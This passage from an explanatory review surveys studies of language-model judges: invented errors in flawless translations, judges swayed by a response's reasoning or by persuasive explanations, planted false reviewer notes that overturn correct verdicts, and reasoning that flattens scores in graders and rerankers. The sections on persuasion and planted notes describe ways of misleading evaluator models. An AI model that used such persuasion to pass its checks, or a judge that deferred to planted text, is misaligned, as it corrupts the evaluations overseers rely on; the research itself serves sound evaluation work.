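Accuracy without a persona would not have shown which judges a strict persona would make worse. Phi-4-mini was slightly more accurate with reasoning than the much larger Phi-4 when neither had a persona, but the strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 12 points and did not lower Phi-4's. A developer who plans to tell a judge to be strict needs to test it with that instruction in the prompt.

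### Errors in flawless translations

Some judging tasks consist entirely of finding errors. Professional translators commonly assess translations under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which they mark each faulty stretch of text, name the type of error, and rate it as minor, major or critical. The score is the sum of the penalties:

$$\text{score} = -(25\,c + 5\,m + n + 0.1\,p)$$

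where $c$, $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of critical, major and minor errors, and $p$ counts minor punctuation errors, which carry a smaller penalty. A flawless translation scores 0. If a judge invents one major error in it, the score drops to −5, the same as for a translation with five real minor errors.

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, applied this scheme to four reasoning judges, ranging in size from 7 billion parameters to 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1). The judges marked errors in translations by around 20 systems per language pair (English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese). The prompt contained a list of error types, three worked examples, and an instruction to write "no-error" under any severity level that did not apply. A fixed rule then turned the marked errors into a score.

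The judges still reported errors in translations that human annotators had considered error-free. The paper shows this in the distribution of scores but does not state how often it happened. Some of the reported errors may be real, since an annotator can overlook an error, and people may reasonably disagree about whether an awkward phrase counts as one. Even after the team retrained one of the judges, QwQ-32B, to mark translations more like a person, minor errors remained the main source of disagreement with the annotators.

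The paper calls the problem "overestimation", which could easily mislead. It mainly describes judges that find errors where people find none, so they overestimate the amount of error and give scores that are too low. A later passage refers to an "overestimated score", which would normally mean a score that is too high. The rest of the paper supports the first meaning, because it reports that retraining corrected the problem most clearly on translations without errors.

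Two attempts to repair the scoring step did not solve the problem. Zhan and colleagues gave the errors marked by the reasoning judge to a second model, which assigned a score from 0 to 100, but translations without errors were still judged faulty. The second model's scores agreed with human scores about as well without the reasoning judge's output, so it was unclear what that judge had contributed. Changing the penalties to 3, 2 and 1 raised average agreement with human scores by only 0.2 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.3 for QwQ-32B.

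The penalties matter little because the study measures agreement mainly by whether the judge ranks translations and systems in the same order as people do. If a judge invented one major error in every translation, all the scores would fall by 5 and the order would stay the same. A judge can therefore agree well with people on rankings while inventing many faults. Those faults would matter to anyone who uses the score to decide whether a translation is good enough to publish, or who passes the marked errors to an editor.

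The study also compares how well reasoning models and their conventional counterparts agree overall with human scores, and the reasoning models did worse in nearly half of the comparisons. These comparisons do not measure errors reported in flawless translations, so they do not show whether reasoning caused the invented errors or whether a conventional model with the same prompt would have reported just as many.

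### How much of the problem is false rejection?

Judges in these studies more often accepted wrong answers than invented faults in correct ones. False acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the wrong one-word verdicts from the three best judges in *SLMJury*, and the share was 70% or more in most conditions of the debate study.

If most of the answers a judge sees are right, these shares understate how much more readily it accepts a wrong answer than rejects a right one. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct and a judge makes 100 errors, 62 of them false acceptances. It has accepted 31% of the wrong answers but rejected fewer than 5% of the correct ones. At the same error rates, false acceptances would make up an even larger share of the errors if more of the answers were wrong.

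On the other hand, some of the false acceptances in *SLMJury* may be correct verdicts on solutions that its software mislabelled as incorrect. The 60% to 65% figure also applies only to one-word verdicts. Reasoning could shift the balance between false acceptances and false rejections either way. It seems to have shifted it towards false rejections for Phi-4-mini under the strict persona.

Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances more serious than false rejections in training. Rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. This comparison is fair if false rejections are random, because the model will still be rewarded for other correct answers. It is less convincing if they follow a pattern. For example, a judge that repeatedly rejects unusual derivations would teach the model to avoid them even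 when they are correct.

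## Adopting the argument of the response under judgment

A judge adopts a response's argument when it follows the steps, finds each one plausible, and accepts the conclusion without checking it in any other way. This usually results in a false acceptance. Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and the question asks for the original price. The response calculates 20% of £80, adds that £16 to £80, and answers £96. Both calculations are correct, so a judge that checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. But the discount applied to the original price, which was £100. The judge could have found the error by solving the problem itself, or by taking 20% off £96, which leaves £76.80, not £80.

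Longer reasoning helps only if the judge uses it for this kind of check, because a judge that repeats the response's two sums ten times will still accept £96.

### The response's reasoning and the judge's reasoning

A response may include its working or give only its answer, and the judge reads whatever is included. The judge may also write its own reasoning, briefly or at length, and a larger thinking budget changes what it writes. Researchers call both the response's working and the judge's reasoning "reasoning" or "thinking".

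Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, compare judges' verdicts with and without access to the reasoning of the model that wrote the answer. They label these conditions "with Think" and "without Think", which can be misread as referring to the judge's own reasoning. The judges gave one-word verdicts in both conditions and wrote no reasoning of their own. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ran a similar comparison with questions about images.

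| Study | What changed between conditions | The judge's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Whether the judge saw the response's reasoning | None |
| Cai and colleagues | Whether an explanation came with the answer | Not requested in the main test, requested in one variation |
| Laddha and colleagues | Whether the judge reasoned before its verdict | None or up to 8,192 tokens |
| Elasky and colleagues | Whether the judge saw a defence or a critic's assessment | Present throughout, length not varied |
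| *Grounded but Not Immune* | Whether the prompt contained a false reviewer's note | Present throughout, with tools |

Only Laddha and colleagues made the judge's own reasoning their main variable, and they gave their judges a reference answer. The other studies show how text in the prompt sways a judge, which can happen without overthinking.

### When the judge can read the response's reasoning

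Tu and colleagues tested ten judges on 500 questions from each of four sets, two factual and two mathematical. The judges had no reference answers. They replied "certain" if they were sure an answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise, so some "uncertain" verdicts may express doubt rather than rejection. The pass rate is the share of answers a judge called "certain".

The weaker judges accepted far more answers once they saw the reasoning. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-32B answered only 35.6% correctly. Seeing the reasoning raised the share of these answers that Qwen3-8B accepted from 63.8% to 93.6%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, and its agreement with the truth fell from 54.6% to 41.2%.

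The same readiness to accept looks like an improvement when most answers are right. On grade-school mathematics, where 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct, seeing the reasoning raised the same model's agreement as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it accepted nearly every answer. On a set of competition problems that Tu and colleagues built with 70 right and 70 wrong answers, seeing the reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's agreement from 67.9% to 57.9% and Qwen3-14B's from 80.0% to 56.4%.

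One answer in the paper misidentifies the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. The reasoning starts by placing the song on the wrong album but is coherent from there, and weak judges accepted the answer after reading it. A response's reasoning can also expose its mistake. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, a model answered 1958 instead of 1957, but its reasoning mentioned that some sources give 1957, and strong judges caught the error.

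The three judges that the paper classes as strong are GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from before 2026. On Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, seeing the reasoning raised DeepSeek's agreement from 63.4% to 76.2% and Claude's from 75.8% to 84.0%, but left GPT-4o's at 74.0%. On DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to the same kind of question, seeing the reasoning lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 88.0% to 51.6% and Claude's from 90.0% to 55.8%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning is more plausible even when its answer is wrong, but they did not measure plausibility.

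### Irrelevant statements in the reasoning

To find out what the judges respond to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into each response's reasoning, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then made the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The table gives pass rates with the statements at the start of the reasoning, for a set of factual questions where 44.8% of the answers were right.

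| Judge | Answer only | With reasoning | True statements added | False statements added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the drop came from the true statements, which only interrupted the text. For GPT-4o, the false statements did slightly less damage than the true ones. The position of the statements also mattered. Qwen3-8B still passed 86.0% of answers when the true statements came at the end, perhaps because it had already read a coherent argument.

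The paper concludes that judges respond to both fluency and factual accuracy. The evidence for fluency is stronger, but it is not evidence of good judgment, because none of the inserted statements was relevant to the answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from passing a quarter of the answers to almost none, so it must have rejected nearly all the correct ones. The experiment also did not plant an error in a step that the answer depended on, so it cannot show whether these judges would notice the mistake in the £96 argument.

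### A plain explanation is enough

Cai and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the explanation. Their judges saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question about it and an answer, but no reference answer. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the 180 answers, 96 of which were wrong. Each answer appeared either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a plain justification written afterwards, the reasoning that had produced the answer, or an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table shows averages over 14 judges.

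| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| The reasoning that produced it | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification. Three language models rated how rhetorical each technique was, and the ratings did not correlate with how much each technique reduced the rejection of wrong answers. In one version of the test, threats, the most rhetorical technique, reduced rejections by 15.2 points, while packing in information, the least rhetorical, reduced them by 14.4. A filter for manipulative language would therefore miss most of the problem.

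The explanations also reversed some firm verdicts. When an explanation was added, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect". With generic text that gave no specific support, they accepted 10%, a rough estimate of how many verdicts would have changed anyway. When the researchers attached reasoning from a different question, all 14 judges became more likely to reject the answer. The verdicts therefore depended on whether an explanation fitted the question, but often not on whether it fitted the image.

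Two recent proprietary judges rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, a difference of two to six answers out of 96, and the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on its verdicts. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%. Luna also rejected fewer right answers, so the explanations did help it. But on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, plausible explanations misled Luna too.

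### A changed threshold or changed discrimination

A judge can accept more wrong answers for two different reasons. It may have lowered its threshold, meaning how convincing an answer must be before it accepts, or it may have become worse at discrimination, which is telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Let $R_w$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and $R_r$ the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

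$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, $d'$, is high when the judge rejects many wrong answers and few right ones. The threshold, $c$, falls when the judge rejects fewer answers of both kinds.

The averages in the table above illustrate this. Without an explanation, $z(0.424) = -0.19$ and $z(0.233) = -0.73$, so $d'$ is 0.54 and $c$ is −0.46. With a plain justification, $z(0.297) = -0.53$ and $z(0.126) = -1.15$, so $d'$ is 0.61 and $c$ is −0.84. The threshold fell substantially, while discrimination hardly changed. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge separately and found the same pattern. The threshold fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, and the small average change in discrimination could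 have been due to chance.

A lower threshold can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. In this experiment accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. If there were four wrong answers for every right one, the same changes under a plain justification would lower accuracy by about eight points. The distinction also matters for fixing a judge, because a stricter instruction can raise its threshold but cannot restore a lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

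Tu and colleagues did not separate the two, but the same formulas work on their published figures. The results for Natural Questions complicate both papers' accounts.

| Judge | Who wrote the answers | Wrong answers rejected, without and with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without and with reasoning | $d'$, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 43%, 9% | 24%, 1% | 0.5, 1.0 |
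| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 55%, 77% | 9%, 25% | 1.5, 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 71%, 92% | 9%, 44% | 1.9, 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83%, 13% | 6%, 3% | 2.5, 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88%, 37% | 8%, 22% | 2.6, 0.4 |

Qwen3-8B fits the pattern that Cai and colleagues describe. Its threshold collapsed, but its discrimination did not fall. The apparent rise in discrimination to 1.0 is based on only two rejected correct answers, so it means little.

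The strong judges' gains look less impressive than the paper suggests. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude became stricter when they read Qwen3-8B's reasoning, and strictness helps when 77% of the answers are wrong. But their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed level or fell slightly. Claude cast doubt on 44% of the right answers after reading the reasoning behind them, up from 9% before.

With DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, the judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude rejected fewer wrong answers and more right ones, and a change in strictness alone can't explain both. A plausible argument can therefore override a judge's own knowledge of the answer, not just make it more lenient, at least on factual questions, where a one-word verdict leaves no room to check anything.

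### When the judge reasons too

In *SLMJury*, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy as a judge on GSM-Plus, the set of altered word problems, fell from 96.01% with one-word verdicts to 85.50% with reasoning. Laddha and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds little when a judge can simply match a number. That could explain why accuracy didn't improve, but not why it fell by ten points. The judge may have followed the student's working and lost track of the final answer.

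The fall in accuracy does not establish that the judge was following the student's argument, however. The figure combines false acceptances with false rejections, and the larger Qwen2.5-7B lost far less accuracy on mathematics under the same prompts. If reasoning inevitably made judges follow the student's argument, larger judges should have been affected too.

Judges without a reference answer remain open to persuasion when they reason. In one variation, Cai and colleagues asked their judges to reason before giving a verdict, and in others they replaced the verdict with a score on one of three numerical scales. Across these variations, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main test. Reasoning may have weakened the effect but did not remove it. When the answer and explanation were a single text, as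 they are in most real responses, the increase was 0.20 to 0.23.

Elasky and colleagues examined what judges wrote before they accepted wrong answers. On the visual puzzles, the errors mostly came from judges that had adopted the answer's interpretation of the puzzle. Such a judge interprets the grids using the answer's rule instead of asking whether another rule fits better. On the programming problems, judges more often took shortcuts when checking the code. The length of the reasoning does not distinguish these mistakes from sound checking, since a judge can write at length about a rule it never tests.

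### Too much reasoning or too little independent checking?

Judges can adopt a response's argument without writing any reasoning of their own. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, judges that gave one-word verdicts accepted up to nine tenths of the wrong answers in some conditions. Reasoning can still make the problem worse, as it may have done for Qwen2.5-3B.

A lack of independent checking fits more of the evidence. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves. The two judges of visual puzzles and the Qwen3.5-35B judge of programs had done so in 78% to 100% of these cases, with or without a critic. All three gained from a critic's first assessment. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's acceptance rate fell by 35 percentage points for wrong answers and rose by about 2 points for right ones, so it became better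 at telling them apart.

The other two judges gained nothing, and they checked less when a critic was present. gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem in 67% of the reviewed transcripts when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also saw a critic's assessment. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 61% to 25%. Both tended to summarise the critic's assessment instead of testing it. Each group had only 51 to 89 transcripts, but sampling error alone can't explain differences this large.

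Low checking rates may not fully explain why these two judges failed to benefit. Their critics were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so even careful checking might have helped little. Five pairs of models are too few to separate the two explanations.

More argument from one side does not have the same effect as a critic. When two authors each defended their own answer to a programming problem, the Qwen3.5-35B judge showed no clear improvement, and Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 score fell by 5.6 points. Extending the debate with a critic also helped little. For the three judges that benefited from a critic, verdicts after the full debate matched those after the critic's first assessment in 94% to 99% of cases. The benefit seems to have come from an assessment that did not start from the author's argument.

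But some judges do check, find the right answer, and still abandon it. *Grounded but Not Immune* describes a judge that confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to a new system, then failed the work because a note in its prompt attributed a negative verdict to an expert. Such notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset.

In 67% of the harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. The paper calls this over-trust. The reversals by the two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, were split more evenly between over-trust, invented evidence and investigations cut short. A panel of three language models classified the reversals, with Opus 4.7 deciding when they disagreed, so one of the judges under study helped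 classify its own errors. The misleading text was also a planted note rather than the response's argument, and judges may defer more to an expert than to an author defending its own work.

The two Claude judges reversed more correct verdicts in runs where they investigated longer, while the open models reversed fewer. These correlations are weak, about 0.2 for the Claude judges, and harder cases probably need longer investigation and leave more room for doubt, so the pattern doesn't prove that more reasoning makes strong judges defer. The over-trust cases do show that an independent check is not always enough, because the judge also has to rely on what it finds.

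Together, the studies suggest that what a judge does with its reasoning explains bad verdicts better than how much it writes. An experiment could test this directly by giving a judge the same thinking budget twice, once to review the response's steps and once to solve the problem without seeing them. If the judge wrote the same amount both times but accepted fewer wrong responses when it solved the problem itself, the cause would be how it used its reasoning.

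### Solving the problem before judging

The obvious remedy is to have the judge write its own answer before comparing. Cai and colleagues tested an instruction like this on ten judges, using answers that came with persuasive explanations. It raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 13% compared with the explanations alone. This is probably a relative increase, since the paper gives differences in percentage points elsewhere. From a rejection rate near 30%, that would be a gain of about 4 points, or a third of the drop the explanations had caused.

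The judges still accepted 12% more right answers than they had without any explanation, so they were not simply turning everything down. A simpler instruction to decide conservatively, which doesn't require the judge to solve anything, did better. It raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% with almost the same acceptance of right ones. The benefit varied widely between judges. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0.

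The test may understate how much solving the question first can help a judge. The instruction to do so was part of the judging prompt, so the judge had presumably read the response's explanation before working out its own answer. A stricter procedure would hide the response until the judge had written down its answer. This would require one extra solution per question, which a developer could reuse when grading several responses to the same question.

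A judge that can solve a problem may still be persuaded to accept a wrong answer if it doesn't solve the problem first. Cai and colleagues paired 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of the questions correctly on average when asked directly, but persuasive explanations lowered the rate at which they rejected the wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Solving first can help most on questions like these, because the judge's own answer is nearly always right.

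On hard questions, a judge can make its verdicts worse by relying on its own answer. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the visual puzzles in the debate study, while the stronger model it judged solved 62.5%. If Gemini 3 Flash rejected every answer that differed from its own, it would reject at least four fifths of the stronger model's correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28.8% and judged a model that solved 60.5%, so it would reject at least half. A judge could avoid this by treating disagreement as a reason to look again, but then it would reread the argument for the response and could be persuaded by it.

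When a judge cannot solve a problem, testing the given answer may work better than producing a new one. In the coat example, the judge could reject £96 by taking 20% off and seeing that the result doesn't match the sale price, without finding £100. In a grid puzzle, the judge could apply the author's rule to every example before looking at the final grid. These checks give the judge evidence that does not depend on how well the author argued.

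Even so, demanding evidence does not always help much. *Grounded but Not Immune* tested a checklist that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 work out the requirements for itself and cite something it had observed for each one. False notes overturned 18% of correct verdicts without the checklist and 16% with it. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced this to 5%, but notes then corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%. At these rates, a judge that started with 80% accuracy would lose about 8 points to the notes without the warning and fewer than 2 with it. The warning would therefore help that judge on balance, though the researchers wrote it knowing exactly which kind of misleading text the judge would face.

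## Losing shades of quality in scores and rankings

Reasoning can make a judge's scores less useful even when every step in the trace is sound. A judge that scores an answer from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each score. Before it reasons, several scores usually have substantial probability. Once it has written an argument that the answer deserves a 4, nearly all the probability falls on 4.

In this invented example, a judge scores two answers, A and B, before and after reasoning.

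| Score | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 35% | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 45% | 55% | 99% | 98% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Mean | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.99 | 4.00 |

Before reasoning, answer B leads by 0.3. After reasoning, both answers receive a 4, and the remaining gap of 0.01 is small enough that a chance difference in the wording of a trace could reverse it. The trace may contain no error, since 4 is a fair score for either answer, but the ranking between them is lost.

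A developer can see the original order only by calculating the mean from the judge's probabilities:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of score $k$. The most likely score, which the judge would normally write down, was already 4 for both answers.

### How much the scores narrow

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this narrowing in judges scoring from 1 to 9. For each case, they took the standard deviation of the judge's probabilities over the scores, then averaged it across all cases. They compared prompts for a brief explanation followed by a score with prompts for the score alone. When GPT-4o scored single responses from RewardBench, explaining first cut the average standard deviation from about 0.8 points to 0.3. The distribution narrowed in all twelve comparisons the paper reports for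 GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

The other two judges were Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for evaluation. All four predate current models, and their explanations were much shorter than the traces of a modern reasoning judge.

With the mean as the score, the judges were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. The 40 comparisons cover scoring one response at a time and scoring both responses in a single prompt. Explanations mostly helped when the judges had to name the better response. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, calculated from the judges' probabilities.

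| Judge | Scoring one response, with explanation | Scoring one response, without | Naming the better response, with explanation | Naming the better response, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

For single responses, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the researchers used the mean score, but by only 1.4 points when they used the most likely score. Most of the benefit therefore came from information in the probabilities that the written score leaves out. When a judge names the better of two responses, the probabilities narrow too, but there are no intermediate grades to lose. The smaller judges also seem to need the written comparison.

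Ties give the clearest evidence that small differences in the mean reflect quality. When the judges gave no explanation, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs and Llama's on 35%. On those tied pairs, choosing the response with the higher mean was correct 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs.

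Narrowing cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy, however. GPT-4o's standard deviation fell more than Llama's (about 60% versus about 40%), but its accuracy fell less (0.6 points versus 6.6). The smaller judges may have written worse explanations. Wang and colleagues also tried only one explanation prompt per setting. Laddha and colleagues report that reasoning models do better at open-ended scoring, so the loss may not extend to judges trained to reason.

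### Strict thresholds

Narrow scores are a particular problem for safety filters, which must raise very few false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested judges that decide whether a text is safe or whether an answer is faithful to the documents supplied with it. Reasoning generally raised accuracy. They then set each judge's threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of acceptable texts, and measured the share of bad ones it still caught. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for safety, caught 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 30.6% and 16.8%.

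Suppose a filter checks 1,000 harmless texts and is allowed to flag at most ten. If reasoning leads the judge to give twenty of them a 99% probability of being unsafe, the threshold must rise above 99%, and the filter will miss every unsafe text with the same score. If those twenty had scored 60%, a threshold of 70% would have left them unflagged and still caught many unsafe texts.

Chegini and colleagues also stopped the reasoning after each token and recorded the probability the judge assigned to the text being unsafe. In one trace, this probability rose from 9% to 99% for a harmless message. The average over all false alarms also rose steadily, but some rise was almost guaranteed because that average includes only texts the judge ended up flagging. The distribution of scores over all texts is better evidence. With reasoning, most scores fell in the bottom or top tenth of the range, while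 without it many more fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

### Ranking search results

Research on search engines provides the most closely matched comparisons. A search engine first retrieves perhaps 100 passages, and a second model, the reranker, puts them in order. A pointwise reranker is a judge that reads the query and one passage and answers "true" if the passage is relevant or "false" if it is not. The passage's score is

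$$s = \frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{false}}}$$

and the reranker sorts the passages by $s$. The usual measure of quality, nDCG@10, gives credit for relevant passages among the first ten, with more credit nearer the top. A perfect order scores 100.

Judging relevance differs from judging answers. A passage can be partly relevant, whereas 85 either is or isn't the sum of 48 and 37. The reranker rarely has to solve a problem or detect a false claim. Most candidates are also irrelevant, so wrongly accepting even a small share of them can fill the top positions with useless passages. The results therefore apply best to judges that grade qualities such as clarity, and they are weak evidence about judges that check proofs.

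*Rank1* (2025) reported that a reasoning reranker scored nearly twice as high as its rivals on several difficult topics, but those rivals had different training. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) removed that difference by building matched rerankers from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The standard reranker was trained only on the labels of about 386,000 query and passage pairs. The reasoning reranker was trained on the same pairs with reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1. The third version was the reasoning reranker with its trace replaced by a sentence stating that it had finished thinking. The researchers tested all three on ordinary web searches (MS MARCO) and on BRIGHT, a set of queries that require reasoning.

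| Model size | Test | Standard | Reasoning | Reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | MS MARCO | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| 3B | MS MARCO | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| 7B | MS MARCO | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| 1.5B | BRIGHT | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 3B | BRIGHT | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| 7B | BRIGHT | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

The standard reranker beat the reasoning reranker at every size. The paper concludes that reasoning does more harm as models grow, but the standard reranker's lead was smallest at 3 billion parameters on both tests. The conclusion better fits the other comparison, in which switching reasoning off lowered the smallest model's score on BRIGHT by 4 points and raised the largest model's by 3.

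Reasoning removed almost all of the intermediate scores on one set of web searches. The largest standard reranker scored 11.4% of passages between 0.1 and 0.9, while the reasoning reranker scored almost none in that range. One query was about how to help a jammed finger, and the passage mentioned a splint but mostly compared jammed fingers with broken ones. The reasoning reranker's trace included the label "somewhat relevant" and the conclusion that this was enough for "true". Its score for the passage was 0.999, compared with 0.374 from the standard reranker.

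Mistaken verdicts explain at most part of the loss. On four of the five web-search sets, the largest reasoning reranker separated relevant from irrelevant passages better than the same model with reasoning switched off, yet it ranked them worse on average. The standard reranker was better at both, so some of its advantage probably came from better verdicts.

### Newer models and ranked lists

*Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, ICLR conference, 2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3 models and also tested listwise rerankers, which read many passages together and write out a ranking. The listwise models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows nDCG@10 on BRIGHT and on BEIR, a collection of standard search tests.

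| Reranker | BRIGHT, direct | BRIGHT, reasoning | BEIR, direct | BEIR, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, 4B | 25.5 | 16.5 | 45.4 | 40.1 |
| Pointwise, 8B | 26.8 | 20.7 | 43.7 | 39.3 |
| Listwise, 4B | 25.9 | 25.0 | 40.6 | 39.8 |
| Listwise, 8B | 27.1 | 25.9 | 41.8 | 39.9 |

Reasoning lowered the pointwise rerankers' results by 4 to 9 points and the listwise rerankers' by 1 to 2. A listwise reranker compares passages directly instead of sorting them by separate scores, so narrowing should harm it less. The two kinds were also trained on different data, which may explain part of the difference. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) found that the quality of listwise rerankers stayed almost constant as responses grew from 835 to 5,131 tokens.

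The reasoning scores were also less reliable as probabilities. If passages with a score of 0.9 are relevant 75% of the time, the error is 0.15. The average error across the range of scores was 0.105 for the direct 8-billion-parameter pointwise reranker and 0.151 for the reasoning one.

Reasoning also made that reranker more likely to accept passages. On web searches, it accepted 35.9% of relevant passages and 14.5% of irrelevant ones with reasoning, compared with 25.5% and 5.8% without. Lu and colleagues tested it on two irrelevant passages for every relevant one, and its average accuracy across the two kinds of passage was higher with reasoning. But in a pool of 5 relevant and 95 irrelevant passages, the same rates would mean accepting about 16 passages with reasoning, 2 of them relevant, and about 7 without, 1 of them relevant.

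In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix pointwise reasoning rerankers with up to 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning made their verdicts as accurate as those of direct rerankers in eight of nine tests, but their rankings still scored 0.3 to 3.7 points lower. Training on relevance grades from 0 to 4 improved both kinds of reranker, and the direct ones stayed ahead. Without these fixes, reasoning rerankers still did worse at 32 billion parameters, although one fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better with reasoning on BRIGHT.

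The paper argues that written reasoning cannot carry all the fine detail in a model's internal state. In one test, a model wrote its label, then its reasoning, then the same label again. Ranking by the first label scored 72.7 on a set of web searches, and ranking by the second scored 68.2. The reasoning may not have caused this drop, because the model could have copied the first label when it wrote the second, which would push the second label's probability towards 0 or 1 whatever the reasoning contained. A control with irrelevant text between the two labels would separate these explanations.

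Chen and colleagues also trained a separate scorer that read the query, the passage and the finished reasoning trace. It still ranked passages less well than the direct reranker, which saw only the query and passage, so it probably relied too heavily on the trace's conclusion.

### One-sided verdicts on mixed evidence

A judge may not use a middle option even when it has one. In *Cherry-pick Override*, fact-checking judges could rule that the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. On 150 claims labelled as conflicting, four judges ruled "supported" or "refuted" 21.3% to 48.0% of the time, even though the prompt forbade this and included three examples of the "conflicting" verdict. A separate panel of three judges, deciding by majority vote, did so on 18.7% of the claims.

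One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel ruled "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

Judges sometimes took a side even after listing evidence for both. Two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had taken a side when asked in a new conversation whether the evidence was mixed. As with the "somewhat relevant" passage, the final verdict left out something the judge could recognise.

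The experiment did not vary the amount of reasoning, so it does not show that reasoning caused the one-sided verdicts. The judges took sides at a similar rate when the evidence was insufficient, which suggests a general reluctance to leave a claim undecided. The paper also relies on the dataset's labels, because its author started but did not finish an independent check of them.

### Averaging several reasoned verdicts

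A developer can recover part of the spread by having the judge reason several times and averaging the scores. If $X$ is the score and $Z$ is the reasoning trace, the total variance of the score divides into two parts:

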